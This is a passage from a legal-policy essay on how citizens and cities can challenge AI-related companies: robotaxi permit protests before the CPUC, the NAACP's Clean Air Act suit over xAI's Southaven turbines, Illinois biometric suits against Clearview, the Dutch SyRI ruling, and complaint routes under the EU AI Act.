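San Francisco also asked for a rehearing on Waymo. It argued that the CPUC had checked the company's application against the minimum requirements without asking whether those requirements were still adequate, given the new evidence of danger. The CPUC refused, and the city and its transportation authority went to court. By then Cruise's cars were off the road, so the case concerned only Waymo.

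At a hearing in November 2024, the city told the California Court of Appeal that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The city lost in January 2025. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the judges gave the CPUC particular deference because the state constitution created it, and they found no abuse of discretion. They also rejected the city's crash comparison as an extrapolation from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).

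The WLBT petitioners had won after the FCC made a similar admission, because it had to find that renewing the station's license served the public interest. The CPUC had to find only that Waymo's safety plan was complete and reasonable, which it could do while agreeing that driverless cars were obstructing fire engines. San Francisco could object more easily than the WLBT viewers could, but the test it had to meet made its objection almost useless.

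### What the protests contributed

The protests' most likely lasting effect is the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* of November 2024, which expanded what companies must report. The new rules were based on a staff proposal from May 2023, four months after San Francisco's protests. When it approved Cruise, the CPUC said that stakeholders' complaints about missing data were justified and that it would address them in this rulemaking. The city probably deserves some credit for the new rules, though the CPUC had always expected to revise its requirements as the industry grew.

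California law has also changed in ways that address the fire chief's complaints. Since July 2026, companies have had to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Each driverless car must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to a remote operator. It is hard to tell how much the city's protests contributed to these changes, because the Cruise accident provided stronger evidence for the city's case.

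### Who can afford to protest?

Public bodies with their own lawyers and traffic engineers have filed most of the protests. A resident can write one for free, but analysing crash data or taking the CPUC to court is expensive.

California solved a version of this problem for utility customers in the 1980s. Its intervenor compensation law lets customers, and groups that represent households or small businesses, recover the reasonable cost of lawyers, experts and other expenses in a CPUC case. A group has to show that covering these costs itself would cause significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, which usually means that the Commission adopted at least part of one of its factual, legal or policy arguments. The group gives notice and estimates its costs early in the case, then claims the money after the final decision. The utility pays and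 recovers the cost from its customers. In a large case about electricity prices, an award can reach several hundred thousand dollars.

Broadcast petitioners would have benefited from a law like this. The FCC let a station repay a group's expenses only as part of a voluntary settlement, which gave groups short of money a reason to settle early. A California utility must pay a group's costs even if it opposes the result. A group can lose its main demand and still recover the cost of the arguments the Commission accepted.

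One drawback is that the money arrives after the work is finished, so a group needs savings or lawyers willing to wait for payment. Another is that the CPUC judges how useful its own critics have been, which may encourage them to propose small improvements that it is likely to adopt.

The larger problem for robotaxis is that the compensation law is meant for cases about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, and Waymo is a passenger carrier. A disability group that protests one of its permits therefore cannot count on compensation. Government agencies are generally ineligible. Even if San Francisco had been eligible, it would have had trouble showing a substantial contribution in 2023, because the CPUC imposed none of the limits the city wanted. The legislature could add robotaxi companies to the law and let them recover the cost through fares, but the CPUC would also need to accept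 safety evidence as a proper ground for protest.

### Later permits

Waymo has continued to expand, and protests have not stopped it.

| Application | Protests | Letters of support | Result | Days to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, December 2022 | 1, reclassified as a response | 39 | Approved 3–1 | 237 |
| Waymo, December 2022 | 1, reclassified as a response | 38 | Approved 3–1 | 241 |
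| Waymo, January 2024 | 5 | 81 | Approved by staff | 42 |
| Waymo, January 2026 | 2 | 29 | Approved by staff | 198 |

The January 2024 application covered parts of Los Angeles and more of the peninsula south of San Francisco. The CPUC (2024) received protests from four public bodies and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. After staff approved the application, several protesters asked the commissioners to review the decision, and the commissioners upheld it in June. Los Angeles then sought a rehearing, arguing that the disputed facts needed an evidentiary hearing, but the CPUC refused.

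*Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo's 2026 application covered more of the state, including those two cities. San Diego's public transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing what happened during a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. It also wanted local governments to have a say and was concerned about taxi drivers, a concern its taxicab advisory committee raised in a separate protest. CPUC staff rejected both protests in August, saying that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that the other objections belonged in a rulemaking.

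In May, however, the staff had asked Waymo for more information about how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its procedures. The power cut alone may have prompted that request, but the transit agency had raised the same subject three months earlier. If the agency's protest helped prompt the request, it did so without meeting any of the six grounds.

### The new rulemaking and the freeway order

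The CPUC (2025) opened a new rulemaking on robotaxis in August 2025. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September 2026, shows that outsiders can achieve more in this rulemaking than in a protest. Several cities and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted companies in the trial programmes to publish where and when their cars operate. Tesla objected that this would reveal trade secrets. Baker sided with the cities, and also proposed publishing the written permission that an airport gives a robotaxi company, despite opposition from Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox.

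The cities got less of what they wanted on suspended permits. San Francisco, Los Angeles and several unions generally wanted the Commission to decide whether a company could resume service, and local branches of the Service Employees International Union wanted the public to have a say. Baker proposed letting staff restore a permit once the DMV had restored its own, and sending difficult cases to the commissioners. The company would have to file a new advice letter, which people could protest, only if its fixes materially changed its passenger safety plan. A company in Cruise's position might therefore resume service without San Francisco getting another chance to object.

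On October 29, ride-hail drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside a California Public Utilities Commission meeting to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. The Commission has since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxis at airports without separate Commission approval, as Hale (2026) reported in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, although the airport must still agree.

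Companies and their supporters argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The study covered about 70 times the mileage in San Francisco's analysis of Cruise and is strong evidence for letting the service grow. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the state's slow permit process more generally. But crash statistics do not measure how long stalled cars hold up fire engines, which was the city's main complaint, so a company with an excellent crash record can still need rules about where its cars stop.

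A good average safety record can also hide a particular weakness. On November 17, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The CPUC had approved the company's latest expansion three months earlier, after telling San Diego's transit agency that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

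## Citizen suits and private suits: xAI's turbines and Clearview's face database

San Francisco could protest against robotaxis because Cruise and Waymo had to apply for permits. Mississippi's regulator had told the AI company xAI that it did not need an air permit for the gas turbines it began running in Southaven in 2025, so the neighbours had no application to oppose. The NAACP instead brought a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act. In Illinois, a private right of action let people sue Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet.

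### How a citizen suit works

Congress put a citizen-suit provision into the Clean Air Act in 1970. It lets any person sue a company that is breaking an emission limit, or that builds a major source of pollution without the required permit. The plaintiff only has to show that the company broke a particular rule, whereas a television viewer had to convince the FCC that renewing a licence would be against the public interest. In Southaven, the main rule requires a permit to build any plant able to emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and the permit requires the best available pollution controls.

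The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the procedure. For most violations, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the EPA. During that time, the company can comply or the government can bring its own case. If the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit. A claim that somebody is building a major plant without a permit needs no notice.

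A judge can order the company to stop or to install controls, and can impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, not the plaintiff, although the judge may direct up to $100,000 of it to projects that benefit public health or the environment. The judge can also make the company pay the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses.

### Injury, causation and redress

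Congress cannot open the federal courts to everyone. Under the Constitution, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court order would probably help.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return "some day" to see the animals. The Supreme Court found no imminent injury because neither had definite plans to return. It also held that Congress could not turn the public's general interest in seeing the law obeyed into a personal right to sue.

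The Court was more willing to grant standing in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). The operator of a waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its limit on mercury discharges into a river 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river, but people living nearby had stopped fishing and swimming there because they reasonably feared the mercury. The Court accepted this as an injury. It also held that penalties could help these people even though the money went to the Treasury, because a fined company is less likely to repeat the offence.

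*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) tightened the standing test for people who want damages. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court let only those 1,853 claim damages for the false alerts, because the other 6,332 had faced a risk that never came about. A risk of future harm can still support an injunction if it is substantial and imminent.

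Lawsuits over many of the dangers people associate with advanced AI would have trouble passing this test. Suppose a federal law required developers to test whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, and let anyone sue a developer that skipped the testing. Suppose a teacher in Ohio then asked a judge to block an untested model. She would be harmed only if someone obtained the model, used it to make a pathogen and released it, and the disease then reached her. A judge would probably call this harm speculative. Blocking one model might also do little to protect her if the same person could use another. Her case could fail even if the developer had plainly broken the law and the danger was real.

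The teacher's main difficulty is the long chain of uncertain events between the release and any harm to her. The number of people at risk is less of a problem, since a polluted river can also injure thousands. She would have a much better case if an AI system had unlawfully rejected her job application.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, first relied on gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, at its Colossus 1 data centre near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over turbines running there without permits. The following month the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. xAI had applied months before the notice, so it is hard to tell whether the threat of a lawsuit made any difference.

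Opponents appealed the permit to the county's air pollution board. The board upheld it 6–1 on December 15, 2025, treating the dispute as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online guide to the case. The NAACP did not sue after its Memphis notice. The guide describes the later Southaven case as the first Clean Air Act citizen suit against an AI company.

xAI had meanwhile begun building another plant less than ten miles away, across the state line, to power Colossus 2. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for turbines in Southaven. The department answered four days later, and the first three turbines were on site by August 1. It considered them exempt from permits because they sat on trailers, which made them mobile, and would stay for less than twelve months, which made them temporary.

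There were 27 turbines by the end of the year. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57 in June, and it later reached 69.

The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued exactly 60 days later. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and the area already had too much ozone. By October the plaintiffs' lawyers put the larger plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons, in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

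Several pages of the complaint describe individual members' lives. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night and worries about asthma. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less and invite relatives over less often, partly because one of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. The lawyers clearly wrote these passages with *Laidlaw* in mind. They have to prove only that people have reasonable fears and have changed their behaviour because of those fears, not that the turbines made anyone ill.

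xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no standing, that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. On October 30, Chief District Judge Debra Brown refused. She affirmed that the NAACP had the right to sue under the statute, as reported by Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. She also held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but did not consider herself bound by it.

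The EPA's own words also support the NAACP. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, quotes a January 2026 rule in which the agency wrote that a turbine could be mounted on a trailer "and still be considered stationary". The rule dealt with performance standards, not construction permits, so it doesn't settle the question by itself, but it is awkward for the government, which has sided with xAI.

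xAI does have a fair complaint. It asked the regulator before bringing in the turbines and got the answer it wanted, yet it may now have to pay a fine for every day it relied on that answer. The Clean Air Act lets a judge reduce a penalty for good-faith efforts to comply, which seems a better response than leaving the neighbours with no remedy for the regulator's mistake.

### Can the government end a citizen suit?

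On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it argued that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, including the power to decide not to. The NAACP was seeking penalties "payable solely to the United States Treasury", so in the department's view it was enforcing the law on the government's behalf without permission.

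The department also said that the turbines powered xAI's chatbot, Grok, which the military was using. A Pentagon official credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during an operation against Iran. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. The state argued that the suit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

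Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could take part in the case but not end it. According to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, she reasoned that Congress had given officials one way to block a citizen suit, which was to start and diligently pursue their own case, and the EPA had brought none. She wrote that Congress wanted people to be able to sue when governments "for whatever reason" declined to enforce the Act. She considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government could dismiss the suit.

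Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking for a declaration that the case could not continue over the department's objection. In her October 30 ruling, Brown rejected xAI's version of the constitutional argument too. She wrote that citizen plaintiffs are not exercising the president's power, because they sue in their own name to reduce harm to themselves.

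The government's position has some support in the law on fraud against federal programmes. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court let the Justice Department dismiss a whistleblower's suit after joining it. But the whistleblower in a fraud case sues on the government's behalf for its losses, and the statute expressly allows the government to dismiss the suit, which the Clean Air Act does not. In *Laidlaw*, Justice Anthony Kennedy also noted that private suits for public fines raised difficult questions about presidential power, which nobody had argued in that case. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi, may have to answer those questions.

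Brown's reading is much more convincing as a matter of policy. The D.C. Circuit let viewers into the WLBT case because the FCC had failed to act for them. If officials could dismiss any citizen suit they disliked, citizens would be least able to sue where the regulator had sided with the company. Officials who think a suit is harmful can still tell the judge why the plant should not be shut down.

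### The permit hearing and the position in late 2026

While the lawsuit continued, xAI sought permits for a permanent plant. Residents spoke at a public hearing in February 2026, and the state approved the permits in March. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Permit Board held a two-day evidentiary hearing in November and upheld its decision to allow 41 permanent turbines. The objectors got the kind of hearing that most petitioners at the FCC never received, but it was before the same board that had granted the permit.

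In July xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The lawsuit may have encouraged this, but the turbines were already supposed to be gone within a year, and the state gave xAI another five months to run some of them because the permanent plant was late (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). State officials still maintained that the temporary turbines complied with the rules. In November, however, they said the company could face $6.1 million in fines over alleged water permit violations (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

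In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued. That request was still pending in late October, almost fifteen months after the first turbines arrived. A plaintiff can therefore win every important ruling and still live beside the running plant until it is no longer needed. Under Mississippi's rules, the new permits would not release the company from liability for any earlier violations.

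The penalty would probably matter less to xAI than an order to stop. One violation at the maximum rate for a full year comes to about $45 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $20 billion that Reeves said xAI was investing in Mississippi. A judge could multiply that figure by finding several violations, but could also set a much lower daily rate.

Even a complete victory in court would restrict only the power plant. An injunction could delay training of new models if xAI had no other electricity, but the company could switch to the grid or to its permitted turbines and run the same version of Grok. Under the Clean Air Act, the court would have no reason to consider whether Grok is accurate, safe or fit to help choose military targets. Somebody harmed by Grok's output would have to sue under a different law.

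### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) bears more directly on the AI system because it regulates the data that face recognition needs. Before a private company collects a person's fingerprint or face scan, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written permission. It must not sell the data at all. A person whose rights the company violates can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. They can also seek an injunction and lawyers' fees. Government agencies are exempt.

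The law gives the right to sue to any person "aggrieved", the same word that had been so disputed in broadcasting. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the written notice and consent the law requires. Nobody had stolen or misused the print, but the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that the boy could sue without further injury, because the law was meant to prevent people from losing control over their biometric data. State courts do not have to follow the federal test for standing, so a state legislature can let people bring claims there that a federal court might refuse to hear.

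The potential damages then grew far beyond what the legislature seems to have intended. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), employees of a hamburger chain had scanned their fingers to use its computers. The state's highest court held, four to three, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle said this could cost it more than $17 billion. The justices acknowledged the problem and suggested that the legislature address it.

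In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, and applied a similar limit to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. For example, a firm with 50 workers who scan a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, could have owed $25 million for a year of negligent violations under the 2023 ruling. Under the amendment, it would owe $50,000 for the same conduct. Judges disagreed about whether the amendment covered cases already filed.

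### The Clearview settlement

By 2020, Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. It converted the faces in them into numerical "faceprints" so customers could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of them. None of the people in the database had agreed to this, and most had never heard of the company.

In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community organisations sued Clearview in an Illinois state court. Some of the organisations worked with survivors of domestic and sexual violence, who might be in danger if an abuser could identify them from a photograph. The plaintiffs asked the judge to order Clearview to change its practices, not to award damages. Clearview argued that it had a free-speech right to collect and analyse public photographs. The judge let the case continue in August 2021,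 reasoning that Illinois could require consent to make a faceprint, even from a photograph anyone could see.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted these restrictions:

- It may not give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database, with no end date.
- For five years, it may not give access to any government body or private organisation in Illinois, including the police.
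- It must let Illinois residents ask it to block their faces from search results, and must pay $50,000 to advertise this.
- It must stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

There were exceptions for organisations that the Illinois law does not cover, such as some banks. Police outside Illinois and federal agencies could remain customers, and Clearview could sell its face-matching software to private companies without the database. The ban on sales in Illinois was due to expire in May 2027.

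Clearview denied wrongdoing, and one of its lawyers said it would not have to change its business. This was partly true, because the company had said in May 2020, while already facing other Illinois lawsuits, that it would stop serving private customers. But the settlement made that a duty the plaintiffs can ask a judge to enforce. The case affected who could use an AI product nationwide, which neither the Clean Air Act nor the robotaxi protests have done. It did much less about police use, which many of Clearview's critics feared most.

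The federal and state tests for standing can interact strangely. In another Clearview case, *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Illinois residents deliberately claimed that they had suffered no concrete injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview had to argue that they had been injured because it wanted to move the case into federal court. The federal appeals court sent the case back to state court, where *Rosenbach* allowed the residents to sue without showing any further injury.

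People who sued Clearview for money got a less useful result. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave members of a nationwide class a 23 per cent stake, then estimated at about $52 million, in the company's value. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so what class members receive depends on the success of the business they sued. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not restrict what Clearview could do.

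### Who can enforce the newer AI laws?

Most recent state AI laws leave enforcement to officials. California chose differently in two laws it passed within weeks of each other in 2025.

| Law | Example of a duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | Get written consent before scanning a face | Anyone whose rights the company violated |
| California companion-chatbot law (SB 243), 2025 | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation |
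| California frontier-model law (SB 53), 2025 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | State attorney general |
| Colorado AI law, as replaced in 2026 | Tell consumers about AI decisions and offer human review | State attorney general |

Under SB 243, an injured person can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute requires an "injury in fact", a phrase from the federal test, so a user who merely discovers that a company has no suicide-prevention procedure probably can't sue. This right to sue is narrower than the one under the Illinois law after *Rosenbach*. Still, a family can rely on a definite legal duty, which is easier than asking a court to decide what a careful chatbot company should have done.

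Families have brought a harder kind of case, over the behaviour of an AI model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida blamed a chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead under ordinary product-liability and negligence law. The company agreed to settle in January 2026. Existing law can therefore apply to an AI model's behaviour, but only after somebody can show serious harm.

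SB 53 covers the developers of the most powerful models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a member of the public who finds that a developer has ignored its own published safety plan can only report it and hope that the state acts. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting certain dangers. The division between SB 243 and SB 53 makes some sense, because a chatbot's victim is easy to identify and a catastrophic risk falls on everyone. But it gives private people the least power over the models that most worry regulators. A judge would have little trouble recognising that a safety plan was missing, so California could have let citizens sue in state court over that failure alone.

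If a company in Colorado refuses somebody a correction or a human review, that person has to rely on the attorney general to enforce the AI law. They may still have a claim under an older law, for example if an automated system discriminates against them because of race or disability.

Federal pre-emption could remove some of these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot override a state statute, but an act of Congress could, and its wording would decide how much state law survived. Congress might, for example, block state rules written specifically for AI but leave ordinary negligence claims alone. Someone suing under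 SB 243 would then lose the clear statutory duty and have to rely on ordinary negligence, as the Florida mother did.

### Settlements, uneven enforcement and small firms

Businesses object that private enforcement produces settlements whether or not anyone was harmed. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million after fearing it could owe $17 billion. Few companies would risk that much at trial, even with a good defence. Michael Greve, a legal scholar whom the Justice Department cites in the xAI case, argued in 1990 that environmental citizen suits had become a way of financing environmental groups through settlements and legal fees paid by defendants.

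This criticism applies more to claims for money than to the two main cases here. The NAACP asked for pollution controls and for penalties that would not go to it, and the ACLU asked for limits on Clearview's sales. Large payouts can also change behaviour. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about its photo-tagging feature. About 1.6 million people received nearly $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 per cent of the total. In November 2021 Facebook shut down the feature and said it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints. It cited wider public concern about face recognition, but the Illinois case must also have influenced the decision.

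Private lawyers also choose cases for reasons that may have little to do with how serious the harm is. Many Illinois suits concerned employers' fingerprint clocks, because a payroll provides a long list of identifiable plaintiffs. An environmental suit needs experts and several years of work, so a neighbourhood that no national organisation is interested in may have no one to bring one. Citizens sued ExxonMobil over a Texas plant under the Clean Air Act in 2010, and the Fifth Circuit did not uphold the $14.25 million penalty against the company until December 2024.

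Enforcement by officials is uneven too. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled it two years later for $1.4 billion. That was more than twice what the Illinois plaintiffs had won, so a determined attorney general can achieve a great deal. But for the thirteen years before that case, a Texan with the same complaint as an Illinois resident could only wait for the state to act.

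Small firms have the strongest complaint about fixed damages, which take no account of a company's size. A 50-person business may not have known that its new time clock required a consent form. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but SB 243 has no such threshold. SB 243 is also unclear about whether a chatbot that omits a required warning commits one violation or a new one in every conversation. California could copy Illinois's 2024 amendment before a court has to decide that question, and could give small companies a short period to correct paperwork errors that have harmed nobody.

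## Complaints and representative actions in Europe: the SyRI ruling and the AI Act

A Dutch association can sue to protect the public without naming an injured person, which a group in a US federal court cannot do. In 2020 a coalition of organisations relied on this right to end SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which the Dutch government used to search linked public records for signs of fraud.

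### How SyRI worked

SyRI's legal basis dated from 2014. Public bodies such as a city, the tax authority and the benefits agency could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run the system, and in practice their requests covered particular neighbourhoods. They could pool 17 categories of data, including people's jobs, debts, property, education and health insurance. A separate agency replaced the names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model had flagged.

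The ministry's inspectors analysed those files again before the participating bodies received "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. People could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but nobody had to notify them unprompted.

### Who sued, and under what rule

Article 305a in Book 3 of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation or association go to court to protect the similar interests of other people, if its own statutes commit it to those interests. It must first try to settle the matter with the defendant. Since January 2020, groups have also had to show that they are representative and properly governed, although judges can relax some of these conditions for cases that have an idealistic purpose and little money at stake. The SyRI coalition sued in 2018, under the older rule.

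The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists five organisations and two individuals as claimants. The organisations included a human rights committee of lawyers, two civil liberties groups and the National Clients' Council, which represents people who receive benefits. *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020) reports that the largest Dutch trade union federation also took part. The Clients' Council and the union gave the coalition the kind of roots in the affected public that the WLBT court had looked for.

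### Why secrecy defeated the government

The judges applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It protects private life, but a government may interfere if the law permits it and it is necessary for an aim such as the country's economic well-being. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But they held that a government using new technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against people's privacy, and that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance.

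The judges objected mainly to the lack of safeguards, so ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* is slightly misleading when it summarises the ruling as a finding that the government's interests were not strong enough. The government would not publish the risk model or its indicators, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the judges that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself, but they could not check this. A person with a mistaken risk report also could not find out what had caused it.

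The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so the model might have treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. The judges found that, without seeing the model, nobody could tell whether the government had dealt with that risk, though they did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

In The Hague, the government had to justify SyRI's intrusion into private life, so its failure to disclose evidence counted against it, whereas secrecy had usually helped American broadcasters against viewers' petitions.

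Just under two years after the coalition sued, the court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The government stopped using SyRI and decided in April 2020 not to appeal. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief against the system and called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law.

The judges in the SyRI case rejected only one set of rules, so the state could still link data and score people under better ones. Amsterdam piloted its Smart Check model on welfare applicants three years after the ruling. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a bill that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law lets certain partnerships of public bodies and companies pool data to look for fraud and organised crime.

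### Which parts of the AI Act apply in December 2026?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. High-risk uses include assessing who is eligible for public benefits, so a new system like SyRI could count as high-risk. SyRI itself might have fallen outside the Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

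The Act offers four routes that matter to an affected public. The table compares them with a complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| Route | Who may use it | What must happen in reply | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | The authority takes the complaint into account under its own procedures | The Act gives no appeal; national law may |
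| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | A person whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects | Whoever used the system explains its role and the main elements of the decision | Complain under Article 85 or sue under national law |
| Access to documents (Article 77) | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority supplies them without undue delay | The Act sets out no appeal |
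| Representative action (Article 110) | Consumer bodies approved by an EU country | A court or authority rules on the claim | Appeal under national law |
| GDPR complaint | A person whose data is at issue, or an organisation acting for them | The authority investigates and reports on progress or the outcome within three months | Take the authority to court |

All four AI Act routes are formally in force. Articles 77, 85 and 86 have applied since August 2, 2026, and the provision on representative actions since July 27. But there is not yet much to enforce through them, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as benefits models until December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

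Systems already in use get more time to comply. If a city starts using a benefits model before December 2027 and does not significantly change the model's design, it has until August 2030. A private company's older system may never have to comply unless its design changes significantly.

For now, people can complain mainly about banned practices and missing disclosures, such as a chatbot's failure to make clear that it is a machine. A ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026.

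### What happens to an Article 85 complaint

*EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that a complainant needs no personal stake in the matter. For example, someone who notices an unlabelled deepfake of a stranger can report it. This is less strict than the rules for US federal courts, or even for petitions to the FCC.

The AI Act guarantees complainants little. Its drafters took the complaints procedure from product-safety law, where reports of faulty products help authorities decide what to inspect. Under the wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance. The Act sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to give the complainant reasons or a result. A complainant could still argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to a court, but that argument is untested.

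The European Commission's AI Office handles complaints about AI systems in the largest online platforms and about most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the July amendments, it "may" act on a complaint. If it does not, the complainant probably cannot challenge this in the EU's courts, because a person can normally contest only a decision that is addressed to them or affects them directly and individually. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the AI Office but not overrule it.

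If a national authority asks the AI Office to act and gives good reasons to suspect a violation, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. A complainant might therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make the request, though the reply would go to the country's contact point, not the complainant.

Companies under investigation have much stronger rights than complainants. The AI Office must send them its preliminary findings before it decides against them, and they can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel a fine. A draft regulation from October would also let the companies' outside advisers see the evidence (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). The Act gives complainants no right to see the company's defence.

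The European Commission gives each person who uses its *AI Act complaints tool* a reference number and tells them if the subject is outside the AI Office's remit. The tool excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, such as testing the most advanced models for systemic risks. Only companies that build products on a model can formally complain about those duties, through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A member of the public who believes a developer skipped a required safety evaluation cannot use either form.

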